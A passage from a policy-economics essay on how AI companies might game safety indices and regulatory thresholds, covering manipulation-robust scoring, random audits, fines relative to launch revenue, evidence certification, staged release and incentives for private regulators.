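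### A field experiment in Kenya

The best field evidence on such scoring rules comes from *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), which reports an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. The researchers built a smartphone app that recorded how participants used their phones and paid them according to the results. The app imitated digital lenders, which use phone records to decide how much to lend.

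To learn how hard each behaviour was to fake, the researchers offered people randomly chosen rewards for changing specific habits, such as making more calls or receiving fewer texts in a week, and measured how much people responded. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and texts were easier to change than calls. Complicated measures, such as how much the length of someone's calls varied, were harder to manipulate than simple ones, such as the average length.

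They then offered people up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners or intelligent. One kind of scoring rule used a standard algorithm to choose the weights that best fitted people's normal behaviour. The other also accounted for how easily people could fake each behaviour. It deliberately fitted the original data less well so that it would work better once people tried to beat it.

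Some participants were told more about the rule than others. Disclosing the rule reduced the standard algorithms' predictive performance by 23% on average, but reduced the robust rule's by only about 8%. So with the robust rule, the assessor could publish its formula and avoid about two thirds of the usual loss in performance.

The paper's original title overstated the result. The researchers have since revised the paper under the titles *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023) and *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026). "Robust" is more accurate, because the rule still lost 8%.

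The method depends on knowing how much effort each feature takes to fake. An assessor could roughly estimate this by paying writers to raise a safety report's score without changing any facts, since a randomised trial on nine AI companies isn't possible. If the writers can raise the score on one criterion in ten minutes but need a week for another, the first should probably count for less.

### What the practical devices cost

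One simpler option is for assessors to replace bands with continuous scores, so that 2.28 and 2.30 bring nearly the same reward. The *AI Safety Index* already publishes the numbers next to its letter grades, but many readers will remember only the letter. Some decisions also need a threshold, because a company either applies a safeguard or doesn't. And continuous scores give every company a small reason to exaggerate, whereas bands mainly give one to companies near a cutoff.

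Hiding the weights makes it harder for developers to tailor their reports to the rubric. Ball points out that secrecy could improve accuracy if it makes gaming less rewarding for everyone, but could reduce it if some parties guess the weights better than others, because that widens the differences in gaming ability. For example, a company that had hired one of the assessor's former advisers might have a large advantage.

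Secrecy also makes it harder for an honest company to find out what to improve. If the score leads to a fine or a ban, the company can't properly contest the penalty without seeing the scoring rule. Björkegren and colleagues note that the European Union's data protection law already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems. That right protects individuals rather than AI companies, but the argument for it applies to any serious penalty. A reasonable compromise is to publish the full rubric and keep secret only which claims the assessor will check each time.

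Changing the weights regularly causes other problems. It makes scores from different years hard to compare. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, repeatedly updating a rule in response to manipulation could also perform poorly and stabilize slowly or not at all.

Choosing the weights at random doesn't help in Ball's model, because parties that care only about their average result still game the score just as much, and the randomness makes the score less accurate. Frankel and Kartik cite other work in which random rewards reduce gaming and improve effort. Randomness is more promising if companies dislike risk, since a company that neglects half the rubric risks being scored on that half.

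Random checks are probably the most useful of these methods. Suppose a safety report makes 60 factual claims, three of which are false. An inspector who checks ten of them at random has a 43% chance of finding at least one false claim, and checking 20 raises the chance to 71%. The developer has to keep evidence for all 60, because it doesn't know which ones the inspector will choose. However, random checks can catch one company and miss another that is equally dishonest. They also require access to records that a company may have good reasons to keep confidential.

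Averaging a score over time removes the advantage of looking good on one day. Frankel and Kartik cite related work on consumers whose purchases affect the prices they are offered later, where a score that gives less weight to recent behaviour can be more informative because consumers are less tempted to manipulate it. But a score that changes slowly can be dangerous when it measures safety. If a safeguard adds 20 points and a company drops it, the company's twelve-month average still includes 18.3 of those points a month later. An assessor could give credit slowly and remove it at once, although a company that expected a sudden loss might be reluctant to try a new safeguard. Assessing the company once, on a surprise date, takes less work than averaging. If every month is equally likely to be chosen, a company that uses the safeguard for only one month can expect the same 1.7 points that averaging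 would give it.

A mandatory change log would list every revision to a safety framework or report, with its date and the reason for it. Readers could then see whether a developer relaxed a threshold after testing a model that exceeded it, though the log wouldn't make the document itself more truthful. The log could also discourage honest corrections, because loosening any rule would attract criticism, even if the rule had been too strict. A developer might respond by writing a framework so vague that it never needs changing. To reduce these risks, an assessor could give higher marks for measurable thresholds and judge each revision by the reasons for it rather than by whether it loosens or tightens a rule.

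### Fines and the value of an earlier launch

Audits can deter falsification if getting caught has consequences. In the simplest case,

expected penalty = chance of detection × fine.

If auditors are equally likely to catch any falsification, however small, and the fine is always the same, falsification has a fixed cost, k, on top of the effort involved. Perez-Richet and Skreta's appendix shows that, with increasing returns or costs proportional to distance, the best falsification-proof rule can then let the chance of a prize jump by k at the threshold. If k is 0.4 in the earlier example, that chance can rise from 0 at −0.3 to 0.3 just below 0, jump to 0.7 at 0, and reach 1 at 0.3. The surplus rises from 0.229 to about 0.245. Once k reaches the full value of the prize, the assessor can use a plain pass mark again.

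Small lies are harder to deter if auditors tend to miss them. Perez-Richet and Skreta consider a case in which the chance of detection, πx, and the fine, φx + φ₀, both grow with the size of the exaggeration, x. The expected penalty is πx × (φx + φ₀), which is close to πφ₀x when the exaggeration is very small. To deter small exaggerations, a regulator therefore needs better detection (a higher π) or a higher minimum fine (φ₀), because the part of the fine that grows with x hardly matters at that size.

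Auditors also make mistakes. If a dishonest developer has a 30% chance of a fine and an honest one has a 10% chance, dishonesty adds only 20 percentage points to the risk. The right to appeal and a high standard of proof protect honest developers but also let some dishonest ones escape fines, so these protections could either strengthen or weaken deterrence.

California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. Suppose that a new model would raise a developer's revenue by 10%, and that a false statement in the safety report lets the developer launch sooner. The table shows how much earlier the launch has to be for the extra revenue to cover the expected fine.

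| Annual revenue | Extra revenue per day | Head start that covers the fine if detection is certain | If the chance of detection is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $137,000 | 7.3 days | 1.5 days |
| $5 billion | $1.4 million | 17.5 hours | 3.5 hours |
| $50 billion | $13.7 million | 1.8 hours | 21 minutes |

These figures are based on revenue rather than profit. If half the extra revenue is profit, the times double, which makes little difference for the largest developer. A launch ahead of a competitor may also win customers who stay for years, which would make the head start more valuable.

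If a false statement brings a launch forward by two weeks and has a 20% chance of being detected, the fine would have to be about 1.9% of annual revenue to deter it. That is $9.6 million for the smallest developer in the table and $959 million for the largest, so a fine tied to revenue would deter large and small developers more evenly than a fixed cap. The total fine under SB 53 could exceed $1 million if a court counted several violations, and any damage to the company's reputation would add to the loss.

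Penalties for false statements do not deter legal gaming, so a regulator that checks only whether statements are true may get reports that are more truthful but less informative.

### Where to spend a limited number of audits

Good audits need scarce experts, so an assessor has to decide whom to check. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) studies a planner that repeatedly gives a resource to whichever party reports the greatest need. The planner can audit the winner afterwards but can't take the resource back or fine anyone, so the only penalty is worse treatment in later rounds. A nonprofit that grades AI companies is in a similar position, because it has no legal powers but will grade the same companies again.

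Dai and colleagues give the planner an adaptive method that, over many rounds, needs far fewer audits than checking winners at a fixed rate. It estimates how often each party would win if everyone were honest, and parties can flag an estimate that they think is biased. The number of audits grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from 100 rounds to 10,000 would therefore roughly double the number of audits, while auditing at a fixed rate would multiply it by 100. The total loss from giving the resource to the wrong party stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the number of rounds. The method also works in two models of imperfect audits, one with random errors and one in which parties can distort the findings.

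The guarantee is less useful with few rounds, because the limit on audits also grows with the cube of the number of parties, which is a factor of 729 for nine companies. The *AI Safety Index* comes out twice a year, so the institute could audit one company in every round for a decade with just 20 audits. The guarantee is better suited to a regulator that handles thousands of incident reports or individual safety claims. A small assessor can still copy the approach by checking a company more often after catching it in a false claim, and less often after several clean results.

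### What a document can prove

An assessor should work out what a document would prove if it were genuine before paying to check it. *Certifying Priority in Evidence-Based Allocation* (Huang and Lee, 2026) studies applicants who can't forge evidence but can leave some of it out. Its main example is a housing office that gives priority to disabled applicants with no disqualifying record as tenants. A medical document can prove that an applicant is disabled, but not that they have a clean record.

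Under their criterion, an assessor can certify a claim if every developer for whom it is true can submit evidence that no developer for whom it is false could submit. Many statements in safety frameworks fail this criterion. For example, a careless company can write "we take safety seriously" as easily as a careful one. Similarly, an accurate list of passed tests doesn't prove that the developer failed no others.

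Separate proofs may also fail to show that all the conditions are met. In the housing example, one document proves disability and another proves a clean record. If the office accepts either document alone, it will let in people who meet only one condition, so it needs evidence that it can combine. Similarly, an AI developer might have one outside report confirming that a model passed a biology test and another confirming that the released model has strong filters. If the biology report doesn't identify the version tested, the two reports don't establish that the released model passed the test.

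When evidence is insufficient, Huang and Lee recommend a sceptical reading, which gives each submission the lowest rank of any applicant who could have submitted it. A grader of safety reports would then score each paragraph as if it came from the least safe company able to write it, so polished prose would barely raise the score. This rule penalises honest developers that lack better evidence, especially small ones that can't attract or accommodate outside evaluators.

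An assessor can make better evidence available. For example, if developers had to register each dangerous-capability test with an outside body before running it, and the results went to that body automatically, a developer could show that it hadn't hidden a bad result. Registration would also expose developers who run many tests and publish only the best score. It would work only if developers couldn't run the same tests elsewhere first, so the outside body would need some access to their computing records.

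Huang and Lee's result also limits how gradual a scoring rule can be. A ranking needs evidence that separates the applicants on either side of every cut-off, so a scale with twelve letter grades needs reliable evidence at eleven boundaries, while a pass mark needs it at only one. Perez-Richet and Skreta's ramp reduces the temptation to falsify by making many small distinctions, but an assessor with weak evidence may not be able to support them all. Much of the evidence in safety reports is a company's own account of itself, so a few well-tested bands could be more trustworthy than a fine scale, even though companies would be more tempted to falsify evidence to cross each boundary.

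## Which findings carry over to AI developers

The theory and evidence on gaming come mostly from schools, hospitals, lenders and polluting plants. The models usually assume many small parties that can't change the rule, an assessor that keeps to it, and natural scores that stay the same. The ramp also requires a prize that the assessor can give with some probability. The earlier example counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Few of these assumptions hold for AI developers, but some findings depend on them less than others.

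### A dozen developers instead of thousands

In Perez-Richet and Skreta's model, there are so many parties that no single one affects the rule or anyone else's result. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute grades only nine companies, and Stelling and colleagues assessed only twelve.

The incentive to falsify a score doesn't depend on how many competitors a developer has, but the statistical tests for gaming need large samples.

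Suppose AI companies got 44% of their scores just below a grade boundary moved above it, the same share that New York's teachers moved over a pass mark. About 72% of the scores within 0.05 of a boundary would then be above it, instead of 50%. A researcher would need about 40 such scores to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The *AI Safety Index* produces 18 scores a year, of which about five would be that close to a boundary by chance, so collecting 40 would take seven or eight years. Even then, the scores wouldn't be independent, because mostly the same reviewers grade the same companies each time.

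In a small group, one company's gaming can also directly lower the others' scores. Suppose an assessor estimates the average inflation and subtracts it from all nine scores. If one company inflates its score by an extra 0.9, the average rises by 0.1, so that company gains 0.8 and each of the others loses 0.1. With thousands of parties, the loss to each of the others would be tiny.

With so few AI developers, an assessor can read every document and question every company. It should therefore look for gaming case by case instead of waiting for a statistical pattern.

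### Developers that help write the rules

A falsification-proof rule works only if the parties can't change it. AI developers mostly can't change how outsiders grade them. They have more influence over laws, and OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 and a year later asked California to toughen it. Developers can change the risk bands in their own safety frameworks themselves.

A developer that wants a lower risk band can falsify the result or rewrite the threshold, and will probably do whichever is easier. Making results harder to falsify could therefore just lead developers to rewrite thresholds more often. To prevent this, someone other than the developer has to set the threshold, or at least make it hard for the developer to change.

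Stelling and colleagues also warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry. Suppose a developer may release a model if it adds no more than 5% to the risk from models already on the market. Ten successive releases that each add the full 5% would all comply with the rule, but together they would raise the risk by 63%.

### Assessors that change their minds

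The Future of Life Institute added two indicators to the Current Harms domain in 2026, one on how companies respond to major safety incidents and one on military use of AI. If a reviewer weighted that domain's nine indicators equally, the two new ones would together make up 3.7% of a company's overall score.

The additions let the index cover harms the previous edition had missed and left companies less time to prepare. But Frankel and Kartik's best scoring rule requires the scorer to commit to a fixed rule, and the additions show that the institute isn't bound to one. Even SaferAI, which publishes its weights, has changed its method between rounds.

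Governments can be even less predictable. In June 2026, the US government barred Anthropic from releasing its Mythos model to foreigners, then lifted the ban within about three weeks, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. When governments have this much discretion, a developer can't easily tell how much a slightly better test result would help it. That makes gaming less attractive, but it also weakens the incentive to make real improvements.

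A regulator that can reopen a case has an advantage over the assessors in the theoretical models, who usually decide only once. A developer that lies to such a regulator to get an AI system approved risks being exposed by new evidence for as long as the system is in use.

### Companies change slowly and models quickly

The natural score in most of these models is a fixed fact about a party. The Future of Life Institute's scores from July 2025 suggest that this isn't a bad description of companies' safety practices:

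| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| Z.ai (then Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | +0.10 |

Every company's score except xAI's changed by less than a full grade step, and those six companies stayed in the same order. These are the scores as presented, and the indicators changed between the two editions, so the companies' practices may have changed by more or less than their scores did.

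Models change much faster. OpenAI first rated a model "High" for cybersecurity in February 2026 and considered one "Critical" by September. A dangerous-capability result can therefore be out of date within months, even if it was accurate when the developer published it.

Real change also makes gaming harder to detect. If a natural score can't change, any change in the presented score must come from falsification or chance. But a developer's score can rise because it hired more testers, and a model's test results can change because the developer retrained it. A before-and-after comparison can't tell these causes apart without evidence about what the developer did between the two scores.

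### Release in stages

A regulator can apply a ramp to release by limiting how many people may use a model at first. Some models have already come out in stages. In early April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos to only a few trusted organisations. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government wanted time to assess its capabilities, and released it to the public on 9 July, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*.

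However, limiting the number of users may not reduce the danger by much. If one user in a million would use a model for a serious attack, a group of 10 million users almost certainly includes at least one attacker. Limiting access to 1 million of them would exclude most of the developer's customers but still leave a 63% chance of at least one attacker. It is more useful to choose who gets access, as Anthropic and OpenAI did.

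Audits suit a ramp better. A regulator could, for example, inspect a developer once more each year for every 0.1 that its score falls.

### When wrongly passing a model is much worse

In the earlier example, passing a party at −0.3 does as much harm as refusing one at 0.3. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a wrong pass could be far worse than a needless delay. Suppose it is k times worse. A party with a natural score s below 0 then has a worth of k × s.

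Perez-Richet and Skreta show that the best rule rises over a range of scores whose average worth is zero. If falsification costs as much as the distance moved, the ramp still has to be one point long. If it starts at −x, it ends at 1 − x, and the average worth is zero when

k × x² = (1 − x)², which gives x = 1/(1 + √k).

| How much worse a wrong pass is (k) | Best ramp | Surplus with the best ramp | Surplus with the old ramp (−0.5 to 0.5) | Surplus with a pass mark at 0 |
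|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 to 0.50 | 0.229 | 0.229 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.33 to 0.67 | 0.213 | 0.198 | −0.75 |
| 9 | −0.25 to 0.75 | 0.203 | 0.146 | −2 |
| 100 | −0.09 to 0.91 | 0.181 | −0.802 | −24.75 |

If a wrong pass is nine times worse, a party at 0 should have a 25% chance of the prize instead of 50%, and a party at 0.5 should have a 75% chance instead of 100%. As a result, more of the safe models have to wait.

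The assessor doesn't need to know k exactly. Because of the square root, raising k from 9 to 100 moves the ramp by only 0.16. But an assessor who ignores the difference and keeps the old ramp does much worse at k = 100 than one who refuses everyone, which would give a surplus of 0.

A high k also makes a pass mark of 1 more attractive, because that pass mark keeps out every undeserving party and its surplus stays at 0.25 whatever k is. For the ramp to be better, a unit of waste has to matter about a twelfth as much as a unit of surplus when k is 1, a fifth as much when k is 9, and a third as much when k is very high.

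Misjudging gaming ability also becomes more dangerous. Suppose k is 9 and falsification costs 10% less than the assessor thinks. Every party on the ramp, and some below it, then gains by jumping to the top, and the surplus falls from 0.203 to −0.043. If the assessor had made the ramp 10% flatter as a precaution, nobody would have falsified and the surplus would have been 0.192. The pass mark at 1 is less sensitive to the same mistake, with a surplus of 0.222, though it still wastes the deserving parties' effort.

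An assessor of dangerous models should therefore be stricter than the original example suggests and leave a margin in case developers can game the score more easily than the assessor estimates.

### Repeated grading and leaks

Most of these models treat falsification as a single decision, but AI developers face the same assessors repeatedly. Suppose a better grade is worth 1 to a developer and faking it uses up 0.3 of that value. If a developer that is exposed loses only that grade, faking it is worthwhile as long as the chance of exposure is below 70%. If the developer also loses the next four grades, which it would have earned honestly, the chance must be below 14%.

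A developer's own staff could easily make exposure that likely. If ten people know about the falsification and each has an independent 2% chance of revealing it, there is an 18% chance that at least one does. With 50 people, the chance is 64%. Large-scale falsification may therefore be riskier for an AI company than giving a school a false address is for a parent.

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models a similar form of exposure, in which the media monitor developers' safety practices and tell users, who can then refuse the product. How well this works in practice depends on whether staff feel free to talk. Three of the index's four Governance and Accountability indicators concern whistleblowing. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

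The risk of leaks mainly deters developers from lying. It does much less to deter them from publishing a lenient threshold or openly choosing a friendly evaluator, because those choices are already public.

### Can a weak safety rule make AI less safe?

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models AI regulation directly. It describes two firms, a developer that makes a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. The firms first agree how to split the revenue. The developer then sets the product's initial level of safety, and the specialist can raise it.

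In the main example, each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, and revenue equals the product's final level of safety. Without regulation, the firms split the revenue evenly and each adds 0.25, so the product's safety reaches 0.5 and each firm makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49. The product is already safer than that, but the requirement can still do harm because the developer now knows that the specialist has to make up any shortfall. With an even split, the developer would do no safety work, and the specialist would have to add the whole 0.49 for a profit of only 0.005.

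The firms foresee this when they bargain. If they choose the split that maximises their combined profit, the developer gets about 88% of the revenue and each firm adds 0.245 to safety. Total safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49, the developer's profit nearly doubles to 0.37, and the specialist makes no profit.

The fall in safety is tiny in this example, but it can be larger. If the firms had to keep an even split, a minimum of 0.37 would change nothing, but a minimum of 0.38 would make the developer stop its safety work and reduce the product's safety to 0.38.

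Requirements for both firms can have the opposite effect. If the law requires the developer to reach 0.5 and the specialist to reach 1, safety doubles to 1 and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. Both firms gain if both do more, but without the law neither can rely on the other to do so. A company may therefore have a commercial reason to ask for regulation even if it isn't trying to hurt smaller competitors.

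Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever the firms in this simple model share the revenue, some weak requirement for the specialist backfires. They also find the effect in simulations where firms invest in performance as well as safety. But they assume that firms either meet the requirement or leave the market, and never fake their safety level. They have no data from real companies.

The effect doesn't appear in the more detailed model in Tsoy (2026), *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, which includes several competing specialists and assumes that accidents become rarer as firms collect more safety data. In this model, minimum safety levels raise safety investment whether they apply to the developer or to the specialists, though strict ones reduce profits and might drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' assumption of quadratic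 costs and their simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. Tsoy's model is also theoretical, and it covers lower-impact errors such as toxic replies, not catastrophes.

The backfiring result therefore depends too much on the details of the model to be a good argument against weak regulation in general. It also has little bearing on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because they place duties on the developers of the most advanced AI models, not just on specialists.

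### Paying regulators to stay vigilant

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) considers a market in which a government requires each AI company to use a private regulator and decides how to pay the regulators. It can pay them a bounty for every unsafe company they catch, or use what the paper calls vigilant incentives, which pay every regulator but take the money back from any that miss unsafe behaviour.

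In the main example, a good regulator spends 1 more than a lazy one. It has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, while the lazy one never does. The payment is 1.2. Companies see how good the regulator is before they decide whether to be safe. The paper's formulas give these profits for the regulators:

| What companies do | Bounty, good regulator | Bounty, lazy regulator | Vigilant pay, good regulator | Vigilant pay, lazy regulator |
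|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behave safely only under a good regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always behave safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always behave unsafely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

Bounties for catching unsafe companies fail because a good regulator deters unsafe behaviour and then has nobody to catch. Vigilant pay makes good regulation profitable when that regulation changes what companies do. But if companies start behaving safely regardless of who regulates them, a lazy regulator earns more than a good one. Regulators may then become complacent, and unsafe behaviour can return.

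The simulations have 50 regulators and 50 companies that tend to copy their more successful peers. With only a dozen AI developers, each planning its own strategy, the results could differ. The results also depend on the government sometimes discovering what the regulators missed. Bova and colleagues don't model companies winning over their regulators, and they acknowledge that nobody knows in advance how often a good regulator would detect unsafe AI. They also warn against relying too much on random spot checks, because skipping an audit won't always be acceptable for AI.

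The closest real-world evidence is the Gujarat experiment, but tying auditors' pay to accuracy was only one of several changes there and may have contributed little to the result.

No comparable test has involved AI companies. Having people or language models play such games would show how those players behave, but not what a company would do. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of language models playing an AI race game, describes its game as idealised and not a full model of a real AI company.

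### What carries over

The verdicts below are about whether each finding helps predict, detect or prevent gaming by AI developers, not about whether any developer has gamed a score.

| Mechanism | Best outside evidence | Evidence from AI developers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to the rubric | Rewriting texts often raised automated judges' scores | xAI's score rose after it published a framework, but later edits by xAI and Google DeepMind lost points | Carries over in part |
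| Pushing a result over a threshold | New York's teachers moved about 44% of near misses over a pass mark | Too few results to test for bunching, and OpenAI twice accepted a higher risk band | Carries over in part: the incentive does, the statistical test doesn't |
| Rewriting the threshold | Weak, since most of the models treat the rule as fixed | xAI dropped thresholds that a model had exceeded, and four companies weakened their pause pledges | Does not carry over: the AI cases have to stand on their own |
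| Publishing the best of many results | The arithmetic holds for any noisy score | Meta tested 27 variants on a popularity ranking, but no safety case is proven | Carries over |
| Choosing a lenient evaluator | Auditors in Gujarat wrongly passed at least half of all plants | Developers choose their evaluators, but Anthropic allowed critical reviews | Carries over in part |
| Waiting for a better round | Families in Tokyo left out safe daycare options | Several late safety reports, but the index gives no bonus for waiting | Does not carry over |
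| Higher stakes making scores less accurate | Mostly theory, and Brazil's exam became a better predictor | Nobody has measured this | Carries over in part |
| Giving less weight to features that are easy to fake | In Kenya, a robust rule lost 8% of its performance, compared with 23% for standard rules | No tests on safety rubrics | Carries over in part: the principle does, but the weights need new evidence |
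| Replacing a pass mark with a ramp | Theory only | Developers already release some models in stages | Carries over in part: it suits audits and access, but not bands that developers set themselves |
| Weak safety rules backfiring | None, and Tsoy's model contradicts it | None | Does not carry over |
| Paying auditors for accuracy | Auditors in Gujarat became much more truthful after several changes | None | Carries over in part |
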